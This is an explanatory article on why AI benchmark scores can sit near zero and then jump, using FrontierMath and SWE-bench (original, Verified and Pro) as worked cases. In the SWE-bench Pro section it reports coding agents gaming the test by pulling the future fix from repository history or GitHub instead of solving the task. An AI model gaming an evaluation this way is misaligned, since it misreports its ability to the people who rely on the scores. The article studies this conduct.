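# AI benchmarks that rose from near zero to high scores, 2023 to 2025

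## Why a score can stay near zero while ability grows

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, built it with more than 60 mathematicians. When it launched on 8 November 2024, none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems, according to Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024). Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April 2025, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the version of o3 OpenAI later released had scored closer to 10% on a changed set of problems. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90%, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery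 with AI.

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Each question or task is an item, and the headline score is usually the share of items solved. The system being tested is usually a model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps. A near-zero score is a best reported score of about 5% or less on a test where guessing would earn almost nothing. A jump is a rise from there to a large fraction of the items within one or two model generations.

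Developers use low scores to argue that their systems are safe. An inability argument holds that a system is safe because it cannot cause a given harm, even without safeguards. The evidence is usually that the system fails a proxy evaluation, a test that stands in for a dangerous task nobody can try directly. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that developers at the time largely relied on such arguments, explicitly or implicitly. But a system can fail nearly every item and still be improving. All-or-nothing marking can hide the improvement, as can items of similar difficulty, broken items, or too little effort to draw out the model's best performance.

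### Long tasks marked all or nothing

FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, according to Our World in Data's notes on the benchmark. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If mistakes at different steps are independent and any mistake ruins the answer, the model solves the problem with probability $p^{10}$.

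| Reliability per step | Success on the ten-step task | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 80% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 97% | 74% | over 99.9% |

Raising reliability per step from 50% to 70% is a large improvement, but it moves the score only from 0.1% to 2.8%. Another 20 points, from 70% to 90%, takes the score to 35%. The slope of the curve is $10p^9$, where $p$ is the reliability per step, so one extra percentage point of reliability adds about a tenth of a point to the benchmark score when $p$ is 60% and almost four points when $p$ is 90%.

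Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) applied the same relation to language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* These models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If an answer has $L$ tokens and all must be right, accuracy is roughly the probability of getting each token right, raised to the power $L$. As models grow, that probability can rise smoothly while accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

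Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that small tests cannot reliably detect low success rates. The lowest score above zero that a test can record is one divided by its number of items. On a benchmark of 100 ten-step tasks, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time has about a 55% chance of solving none. When they generated more test data for two arithmetic tasks, every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance, including the small ones.

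The arithmetic can also run backwards, from reliability to the length of task a model can manage. Under the same assumptions, the length at which success falls to a rate $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

a formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use to argue that tests made of short tasks understate progress. For even odds of success, a step reliability of 90% allows about 7 steps, 97% about 23 and 99% about 69. A test of single steps would show the last of these gains as a mere two points.

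Real systems break the assumptions, and Sinha and colleagues measured by how much. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the experiment, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of an unbroken run of correct totals fell below half within 15 turns. Reliability dropped as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. When the experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. So $p^{10}$, with $p$ measured on a first step, can be too high, though it can also be too low because some systems notice and repair their mistakes.

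Researchers still dispute whether a constant failure rate describes longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) has roughly the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. This would give every agent a half-life. Later fits appeared to show the failure rate falling as a task proceeds, and Ord changed his mind. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the rate is constant or falling, because agents with a constant rate can produce the same curve as agents with a falling rate if their tasks differ in difficulty. Running the same task more than once helps to separate the two explanations, provided the runs are independent. The ten-step table is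 therefore best read as a demonstration that steady gains can look abrupt, not as a model of any particular benchmark.

### Items of similar difficulty

There is a more general way to write the same idea, which does not need steps. Let $Z_s$ be a score that nobody observes, measuring how close a model of scale $s$ comes to solving an item, and let $\tau$ be the level it has to reach. The observed success rate is

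$$A_s = \Pr(Z_s > \tau).$$

Zhilin Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), uses this form to show how a smooth change in $Z_s$ can produce a sharp change in $A_s$. A small increase in $Z_s$ barely changes $A_s$ when typical values of $Z_s$ are far below the threshold, but the same increase close to the threshold moves a lot of probability above it.

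A benchmark has many items, each with a threshold of its own, and the spread of those thresholds decides how steep the total looks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, gives a convenient formula. A model of ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$\sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}},$$

and the expected benchmark score is the average of this over the items.

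The same gain in ability can change scores by different amounts on two benchmarks with the same average difficulty. Suppose that average is 5, but every item on the "bunched" benchmark has difficulty 5, while difficulties on the "spread" benchmark run evenly from 0 to 10. A model of ability 0 scores 0.7% on the bunched benchmark and 7% on the spread one. When its ability rises to 2, the scores become 5% and 21%. The improvement is clear on the spread benchmark, but the bunched score still looks like near-total failure. When its ability rises from 2 to 8, the bunched score goes from 5% to 95% and the spread score from 21% to 79%.

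Test designers call the low end of such a curve a region of low information. The 2026 paper *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that an item gives the most information about models that are about equally likely to pass or fail it. In the formula above, the information in one answer is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the model succeeds once in a hundred tries. It therefore takes about 25 of these very hard items to learn as much about a weak model as one item that it has an even chance of passing.

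Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a benchmark's ability to detect improvement depends on its widest gap, meaning the widest range of difficulty with no items in it. If a model improves only within a range no wider than that gap, then in the worst case no statistical test on the benchmark can detect the improvement, however many times the testers repeat the items. If the improvement covers a wider range, enough repetition will reveal it. The researchers estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that large gaps were common. Item difficulties were also far from evenly spread in ten of the 25.

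*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a narrow range of difficulty in BoolQ and HellaSwag, two older tests of reading and common sense, so the pattern is not limited to hard tests. But test designers who want current models to score low have reason to leave out easier items. A test with an even spread of difficulty can also mislead when only the total score is published. Zhilin Zhao describes a mixture of easy and hard items in which results on the easy ones stall or decline while results on the hard ones improve, so the total stays flat and then seems to rise suddenly.

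### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a given model. It includes the wording of instructions, the tools in the scaffold, extra training on similar tasks and the amount of computation allowed for each answer. A low score with poor elicitation is weak evidence of what the model can do. Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a case in which two researchers raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, by up to twenty times, partly by letting the model use tools and write out its reasoning. A twentyfold gain would raise a score of 4% to 80% without any change to the model.

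Gains of that size are not typical. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score on FrontierMath rose from 25% to 29% with ten times its usual token budget. With the usual budget, the model had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems. In the first FrontierMath test, Besiroglu and colleagues let the models write and run Python code, check intermediate results and try again, yet the best model still solved under 2% of the problems.

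Elicitation poses a difficulty for safety because testers can always try some further improvement. The Google DeepMind report concedes this and leaves open how much effort is enough. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) accept that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for any given task. They ask testers either to do about as well as the people who might misuse the system, or to keep watch and reassess the system as scaffolds improve.

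### Faulty items

A faulty item has an error in its statement, answer or grader, so a correct solution can count as a failure. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the usual causes in software benchmarks are requirements that appear only in the hidden tests and tests that reject behaviour the instructions allow. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12, some of which made a task impossible to solve.

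Estimates of how often such faults occur vary widely. A second review of some FrontierMath problems at launch found errors in about 1 in 20. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated audit of 168 benchmarks that flagged critical issues in more than a quarter of the tasks. Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

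Faulty items like these lower the highest possible score, so they take many more points off high scores than low ones. If a quarter of the items are impossible, a system that could solve 4% of sound items scores 3%, and one that could solve 80% scores 60%. Faulty items can hold a score near zero only if nearly all the items are broken, or if the sound ones happen to be the hardest. When the maintainers repair a benchmark between two model releases, part of the apparent gain comes from the repair.

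### When the ability itself changes

Some jumps reflect a real and rapid change in what models can do, most likely because of a new training method. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. It introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, solved none of them. Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code, solved 28.8%. GPT models of comparable size without that training stayed near zero even with 100 attempts at each problem, so more attempts could not replace the training. GPT-3's score of zero still slightly understated its ability, because the same researchers had already seen it write simple programs.

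The Codex case also shows that the line between ability and elicitation can be blurry. Clymer and colleagues count extra training as part of elicitation. They say a developer who wants to argue that a system lacks an ability should first train it on the proxy tasks and show that it still fails. By that standard, GPT-3's score of zero was evidence about the model as it stood, but not good evidence that it could not be made to program.

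Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, brought a larger change. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn when it had to answer immediately. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode completed over 2,100. The reasoning models had both new training and more computation per answer, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The same problem applies to most of the jumps in benchmark scores after late 2024.

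A higher score can also come from contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test items or their answers. Contamination does not improve the ability being tested.

### Finer measures than a single attempt

The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of items that a system solves in a single attempt. pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues run each item $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct attempts, and average the following quantity over all items:

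$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an item and two are correct. Its pass@1 on that item is 0.2, and its pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78. The simpler formula $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5$ gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives too low a value on average.

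pass@k can separate situations that pass@1 runs together. A pass@1 of 2% might mean that a model always solves 2% of the items and never solves the rest. Or it might mean that the model solves every item once in fifty tries. With 50 attempts the first model still scores 2%, and the second scores 64%. The second is plainly closer to a jump, because its developer needs only to make an existing success more frequent. Both patterns occur within a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The last of these would usually look like a failure, and yet 100 attempts would crack it about 39% of the time.

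Repeated attempts are informative only when guessing is unlikely to succeed. On a multiple-choice test, enough guesses will eventually answer every question correctly. FrontierMath avoids this by using answers that are large numbers or complicated expressions, which a guesser would get right less than 1% of the time. Repeated attempts are most useful on problems a model rarely solves, but those problems also require the most attempts. Epoch AI calculated that a model with a 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step problem needs 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving it at least once, so 32 or even 100 failures in a row do not show that a problem is out of reach.

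Partial credit gives marks for incomplete or partly correct work. For a program, it might be the share of automatic tests that the code passes. APPS, an earlier set of programming problems, used this measure because so few programs passed every test. When two models both score zero on pass@1, partial credit can show that one of them writes code that passes most of the tests. It can mislead if it rewards resemblance to a good answer. When Chen and colleagues scored programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution, incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

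A subtask score records which intermediate steps of a longer task were completed. It comes closest to measuring $p$ in the ten-step table directly, and it shows where systems fail. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) gives a small example. Of the 19 models tested on its benchmark, those trained with less than a certain amount of computation scored near zero, and above that amount scores rose suddenly. In one group of problems the last step was a simple division, which hardly counts as a new ability. Based on accuracy at each step, the paper concludes that accumulating errors may explain the pattern.

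Answer likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not it gives that answer. This probability can rise a millionfold, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, while pass@1 stays near zero. But it doesn't always give early warning of a rise in scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found two multiple-choice tests on which answer likelihood also began to improve only after a threshold in training. The measure is also harder to use with a reasoning model, because the probability of the final answer depends on the working before it.

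### The selection problem

SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software faults, is famous because its scores jumped, as are FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. A benchmark on which every model has scored 1% for three years attracts much less interest, so the famous cases cannot show how often a near-zero score precedes a jump. Ten jumps might come from twelve benchmarks with near-zero scores, or from two hundred. Estimating the rate would require listing every benchmark with a near-zero score on some past date, regardless of what happened next, and tracking all their later scores.

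Selecting cases by their outcome can distort estimates of quantities that seem to have little to do with the selection. Ruiqi Zhao gives an example from the study of agents' failure rates, where the true value of the quantity being estimated is 1. The estimate converges to 1.73 if each task is included with probability equal to the agent's chance of solving it, and to 1.14 if that probability is the agent's chance of failing.

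A collection of known jumps can't show how reliably a warning sign predicts a jump. Even if pass@k or partial credit had risen before every jump in the collection, it might also have risen on many benchmarks where pass@1 then did not rise, and the collection leaves out those false alarms. It can still show that a signal was absent before a particular jump, because one clear case is enough for that.

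## SWE-bench: from 2% to about 80% of software issues

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether models can fix 2,294 issues from real software projects. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best of the five models that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues tested in *SWE-bench* (2023), solved 1.96% of them. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of a 500-issue subset. The two scores are hard to compare because reviewers had removed faulty issues from the subset, developers had built better scaffolds, and models had learned some of the answers in training.

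### One item from start to finish

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. A repository holds a project's code, an issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. Each SWE-bench item comes from a pull request that resolved an issue in one of 12 popular Python repositories.

One SWE-bench task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that HuberRegressor, a tool for fitting lines to data, crashed when the data consisted of true-or-false values. The user expected it to convert them to numbers, as the library's ordinary linear regression does. The system being tested gets this report and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The maintainers had fixed the problem by passing an extra argument to an existing function that checks the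 data. Claude 2 instead wrote a small new function to convert the values.

The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the system never sees. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the maintainers' fix is in place. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken the rest of the program. This item has one fail-to-pass test, which covers true-or-false data, and nine pass-to-pass tests. An item counts as solved only if the patch passes every test. Claude 2's patch passed all ten, so the item counted as solved even though the maintainers' solution was neater.

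The median item has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the maintainers' fix changes about 15 lines in a single function. The repository has about 400,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the ones to change.

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded any candidate that would not install or had no test that went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Nobody checked by hand whether the issue text contained enough information to pass the tests, which mattered a good deal later.

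No model of the time could read a whole repository at once, so the researchers used a keyword search to pick files that resembled the issue text, pasted them into the prompt and asked for a patch. The model could not open another file, run any code or try again. When the researchers allowed 27,000 tokens of retrieved text, the search missed every relevant file for almost half of the issues. With this set-up, ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17% of the issues in the benchmark, and GPT-4 solved none of the issues in a random quarter of it.

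### The scores in order

| Date | System | Items | Scaffold | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original, all 2,294 | Keyword retrieval, one answer | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Devin | Original, random 570 | Cognition's own agent | 13.86% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Original, all 2,294 | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Original | Agentless | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified, 500 | Agentless | 33.2% |
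| December 2024 | o3 | Verified | OpenAI's own | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified, 477 of the 500 | OpenAI's own | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified, 500 | Anthropic's own | 80.9% |

In a popular summary of this history, AI systems rise from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The best score published in 2023 without outside help was 1.96%. The 4.4% appears to be Claude 2's retrieval result, rescored on the Verified items, which did not exist until August 2024. The 71.7% is o3's score in an agent scaffold. The summary therefore counts the effect of a change in scaffold as part of a year of progress in AI. For one model, changing the scaffold alone raised the score nine- or tenfold.

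The Verified scores are not perfectly comparable with each other either, because some developers left out items that would not run on their machines. In the worst case, if GPT-5 had failed all 23 items that OpenAI omitted, its score would have been 71.5%. Epoch AI leaves out 16 items for the same reason, and calculates in *SWE-bench Verified* that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points.

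### Better scaffolds

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a month after the SWE-bench paper. The model solved 1.31% of the benchmark's issues with keyword retrieval. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, put the same model into their own scaffold without further training, and it solved 12.47% of the same issues.

At each turn in SWE-agent, the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the result. The model can search the repository, view a file 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines and run programs. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error. In a typical successful run, the model writes a script that reproduces the bug, finds the faulty code, edits it and runs the script again. Half of the successful runs took 12 turns or fewer.

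Yang and colleagues tested which parts of this mattered. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier items, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% with retrieval, 11% with an ordinary Linux command line and 18% with SWE-agent. So slightly more than half of the gain came from letting the model browse files and run code, and the rest came from commands designed for it. Without the special edit command the score fell to 10.3%, and without the syntax check it fell to 15%. With one search tool the model scored 12%, which was worse than the 15.7% it scored with no search commands. That tool showed matches one at a time, as a programmer's text editor does, and the model paged through all of them until it reached its spending limit or filled its context window.

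The extra turns also raised the average cost of a successful run from $0.13 with retrieval to $1.59 with SWE-agent, so the comparison includes a twelvefold increase in spending on computation. Raising the $4 limit would probably have added little, since 93% of the solved items finished before reaching it.

Devin, a commercial agent, had reached a similar score two months earlier. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives 79 successes on 570 randomly chosen items. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between the two agents' scores could be due to chance. Cognition did not name the models inside Devin, so its result can't be used to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. GPT-4 provides better evidence. By August 2024, its published scores on Lite ranged from 2.7% with retrieval to 28.3% with the CodeR scaffold, according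 to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

The original 2% score therefore mostly reflected the retrieval set-up. Jimenez and colleagues had said they were testing only the simplest approaches, and had suggested agents as a next step.

The gain from a good scaffold varies by model, though. Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval, 3.79% to 1.31%, but trailed it with SWE-agent, 10.46% to 12.47%. Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo.

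### Corrected items

In March 2024, Cognition had already noticed that the tests for one item, from the web framework Django, required an error message in the maintainers' exact words, which the issue did not give. A system could pass only by luck or by having seen the answer.

OpenAI, which used SWE-bench to help judge the risks of its own models, hired 93 software developers to check the benchmark for faulty items. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen items. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any item in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining items.

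GPT-4o, using the open-source scaffold Agentless, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. The score doubled partly because Verified's items are easier. The reviewers judged that 77.8% of the original items would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with over 90% of Verified's. When OpenAI compared items of similar difficulty, scores were still higher on Verified at each difficulty level, as expected if the review had removed items that nobody could solve.

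Few of the discarded items can have been strictly impossible, however. About 539 of the 1,699 items survived the review, so Verified contains nearly all of them, and GPT-4o's success rate on the discarded ones follows from the published figures:

$$\frac{0.16 - 0.317 \times 0.332}{0.683} \approx 0.08.$$

GPT-4o solved about 8% of the discarded issues, roughly a quarter of its rate on the sound ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its filter was probably too strict.

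Correcting for faulty items doubled GPT-4o's score, raising it by 17 points. The same doubling would have added about two points to Claude 2's score, so faulty items were only a small part of the reason the first scores were near zero.

### Better models

From August 2024 the items stayed almost the same, and the best score rose from 33.2% to 71.7% in four months and to 80.9% in fifteen months. Developers were still changing their scaffolds during that time, but results with the simplest scaffold available give a rough lower limit on what the models contributed. The SWE-bench team keeps a leaderboard on which every model gets only a command line. GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, scored 59.9% there, about 27 points more than the larger, older GPT-4o had scored with the best of several open-source scaffolds. A better scaffold is unlikely to explain that gap.

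A comparison over a longer period has to use scores from different sets of issues. GPT-4 Turbo with only a command line solved 11% of Lite in spring 2024, and GPT-5 Mini later solved 59.9% of Verified. OpenAI found that moving from Lite to Verified raised scores much less than moving from the full original set to Verified, so most of this difference is probably due to the models too.

Because o3 and GPT-5 Mini are reasoning models, it is again hard to tell how much of the models' improvement came from new training and how much from extra computation.

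Keeping the scaffold fixed does not fully isolate the model's effect either. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research organisation, ran several models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench from the company Scale AI. It used both a plain command-line scaffold and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex than in the plain scaffold, while the later GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points higher. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 therefore looks about 21 points larger in the plain scaffold than in Codex. Codex also helped small models more. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 37.4% without it and 52.1% with it, close to the full-size model's score.

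Anthropic's models show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.5 in CAIS's plain scaffold, but only 1.8 points higher in Anthropic's published scores. Epoch AI found that its own fixed scaffold was limiting models' scores. In February 2026, it rebuilt the scaffold, raised the token limits and reran the main models. Their scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI removed the old results from its default chart.

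### Signals before and during the rise

In their first experiments, Jimenez and colleagues also gave the models the files that the maintainers had changed. Claude 2 then solved 4.8% of the items, and 5.9% when it was shown only the code around the necessary change in those files. The 4.8% result showed that poor retrieval had made Claude 2 miss more than half of the items it could otherwise have solved. It was public before the first agents arrived, and Cognition used it as the number to beat. SWE-agent and Devin went well past it without being told which files to open, although the result had seemed to suggest that perfect searching could bring a model only to about 5%. Both agents could run code and correct their own mistakes, which the test with supplied files did not measure.

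Another early figure was the share of patches that applied, meaning that the grader could insert them into the code. In the paper's revised version, this is 43% for Claude 2 and 27% for GPT-4 Turbo, so most of their answers failed before any test ran. If the unusable patches had been as good as the usable ones, correct formatting alone would have raised both models' scores to just under 5%. The low share of usable patches was a fairly plain sign of weak elicitation, but it would have been a misleading measure of ability. SWE-Llama 13b, a small model that the researchers had trained to write patches, produced usable ones 54% of the time but solved only 0.7% of the items.

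Partial credit would have added little to Claude 2's score. When the model was given the right files, 1,078 of its patches applied. Of these, 110 solved the item, 61 either passed some of the fail-to-pass tests or passed all of them but broke something else, and 907 passed none of the fail-to-pass tests. Counting the 61 partial successes in full would have raised the score from 4.8% to only 7.5%. A patch can't pass only some of these tests when an item has just one, as the median item does.

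Systems became better at locating faults at the same time as their scores rose, not earlier. Yang and colleagues compared the files each system edited with the files the maintainers had edited, using the F1 measure, which penalises both missed and unnecessary files. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo reached 59%, and retrieval with Claude 3 Opus reached 45%. The share of issues solved more than tripled between the same two systems. A forecaster who watched only the file measure would have seen a modest improvement, published in the same paper as the higher score.

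For the same paper, GPT-4o sorted 248 of SWE-agent's failures on Lite by cause, agreeing with the researchers on 13 of the 15 cases they checked. In 52% of the failures, the agent had changed a reasonable part of the code but got the repair wrong or made it too narrow. In another 23%, it got stuck in a loop of failed edits. The analysis came out seven months before o3 and suggested that many failures happened late in the task, after the agent had found the right place in the code, and that nearly a quarter came from trouble using the editor. Because it covered only one point in time, it could not show a trend or indicate how soon the remaining problems would be solved.

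Repeated attempts did better. There was no pass@k figure while the score was near zero, because Jimenez and colleagues thought further attempts too expensive and generated one patch per item. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on Lite in spring 2024:

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 17.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 31.3% | 32.7% |

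With repeated attempts, the system could solve nearly twice as many items as its headline score indicated. From the third attempt on, attempt number $k$ added about $6.7/(k-1)$ points, so the total grew roughly logarithmically, with no visible upper limit. If that pattern had held, 100 attempts would have solved a little over half of the items.

In June 2024 CodeR raised GPT-4's score on the same 300 items to 28.3%, most of the way to what SWE-agent had scored with six attempts. For this one step, pass@k (the share of items solved at least once in k attempts) correctly indicated that scores would rise, but at most a few weeks in advance. It couldn't be used to predict the earlier rise from 2% to 13% because nobody had measured it in time.

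### Memorised answers and the last few points

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 items that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the issue did not mention.

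The 59.4% applies only to the hard items. The 82 flawed items make up 16.4% of Verified. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score 83.6%. A score of 80.9% is so close to that limit that further gains would mean very little.

Some models had also picked up information in training that the issues left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around that version. Those 31 items account for 6.2 points, about the same as the entire six-month gain. OpenAI doesn't report how many of them earlier models had also solved, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, that gain is poor evidence that models had become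 better at programming.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each Verified item for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not leaked the answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the maintainers' fixes or details of the issue text, and Gemini did so for one item from its ID alone. The exercise shows that all three were trained on some of the benchmark, but not how often they needed that memory to solve an item.

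Contamination cannot explain the first rise. GPT-4 Turbo had the same training data when it scored 1.31% with retrieval and 12.47% with SWE-agent. A better scaffold might help a model use what it remembers, but then older issues should have been easier, because their fixes had been online for longer. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo instead solved 23% of the Lite items from 2023 and 17% of those from before 2020. Claude 2, when given the right files, did only slightly better on older issues, solving 4.9% of those from before 2023 and 4.2% of the later ones. The 2023 group on Lite has only 30 items, so the first comparison is weak on its own, but neither comparison suggests that the models relied much on memory.

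The large rise in the middle, from 33% to about 75%, is less certain because newer models were more likely to have been trained on the fixes, which by then had spread to many more places online. The best check is whether the models also improved on items they were less likely to have memorised.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer than the old ones and cover four programming languages. OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on Pro and found fewer and milder cases of memorised material, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that the best score on the public tasks still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memory of the old tasks cannot have produced this rise.

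The best initial score on Pro was 23.3%, when models were already scoring about 75% on Verified. Memorization need not explain the whole gap, because the Pro tasks are harder and CAIS's experiment shows that the choice of scaffold alone could lower GPT-5's score by about 25 points.

Agents taking Pro could also look up answers. In some versions of the test, the repository's history included the future fix. CAIS found agents searching the history for the answer or downloading the repaired code from GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses before running its own tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped Pro after finding that some models copied fixes in this way.

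The only estimate of how much leaked answers inflated scores is second-hand. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 had found an existing fix. When Cursor removed the history and the internet connection, the model's score fell by 14 points. If the original score was near 80%, look-ups lay behind about 50 points of it. The model lost only 14 points without them, so it could evidently solve most of those issues by itself. That loss is also small compared with the 57-point rise. If Cursor's result is typical, leaked answers inflated the top scores on Pro a good deal but did not cause the rise.

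Pro's graders are no better than Verified's. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. It counted 200 broken tasks in an AI-assisted review, and a separate panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified in February but withdrew the recommendation in July.

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had published its own audit of Pro's graders in May 2026. Datacurve reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives in its announcement, while VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives 8.5% and 24%. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked an AI judge whether each patch really worked. The 900 attempts covered only 30 tasks, so a few unusually bad graders could have changed the results substantially.

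The top score on Pro does not fit Datacurve's error rates. If graders rejected 24% of correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score 76%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either the 30 tasks were worse than average, or the leading models had information about the hidden tests that the task descriptions do not contain. OpenAI's estimate fits the score more easily. If 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points, which is possible because some broken tasks are too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would accept an incomplete solution.

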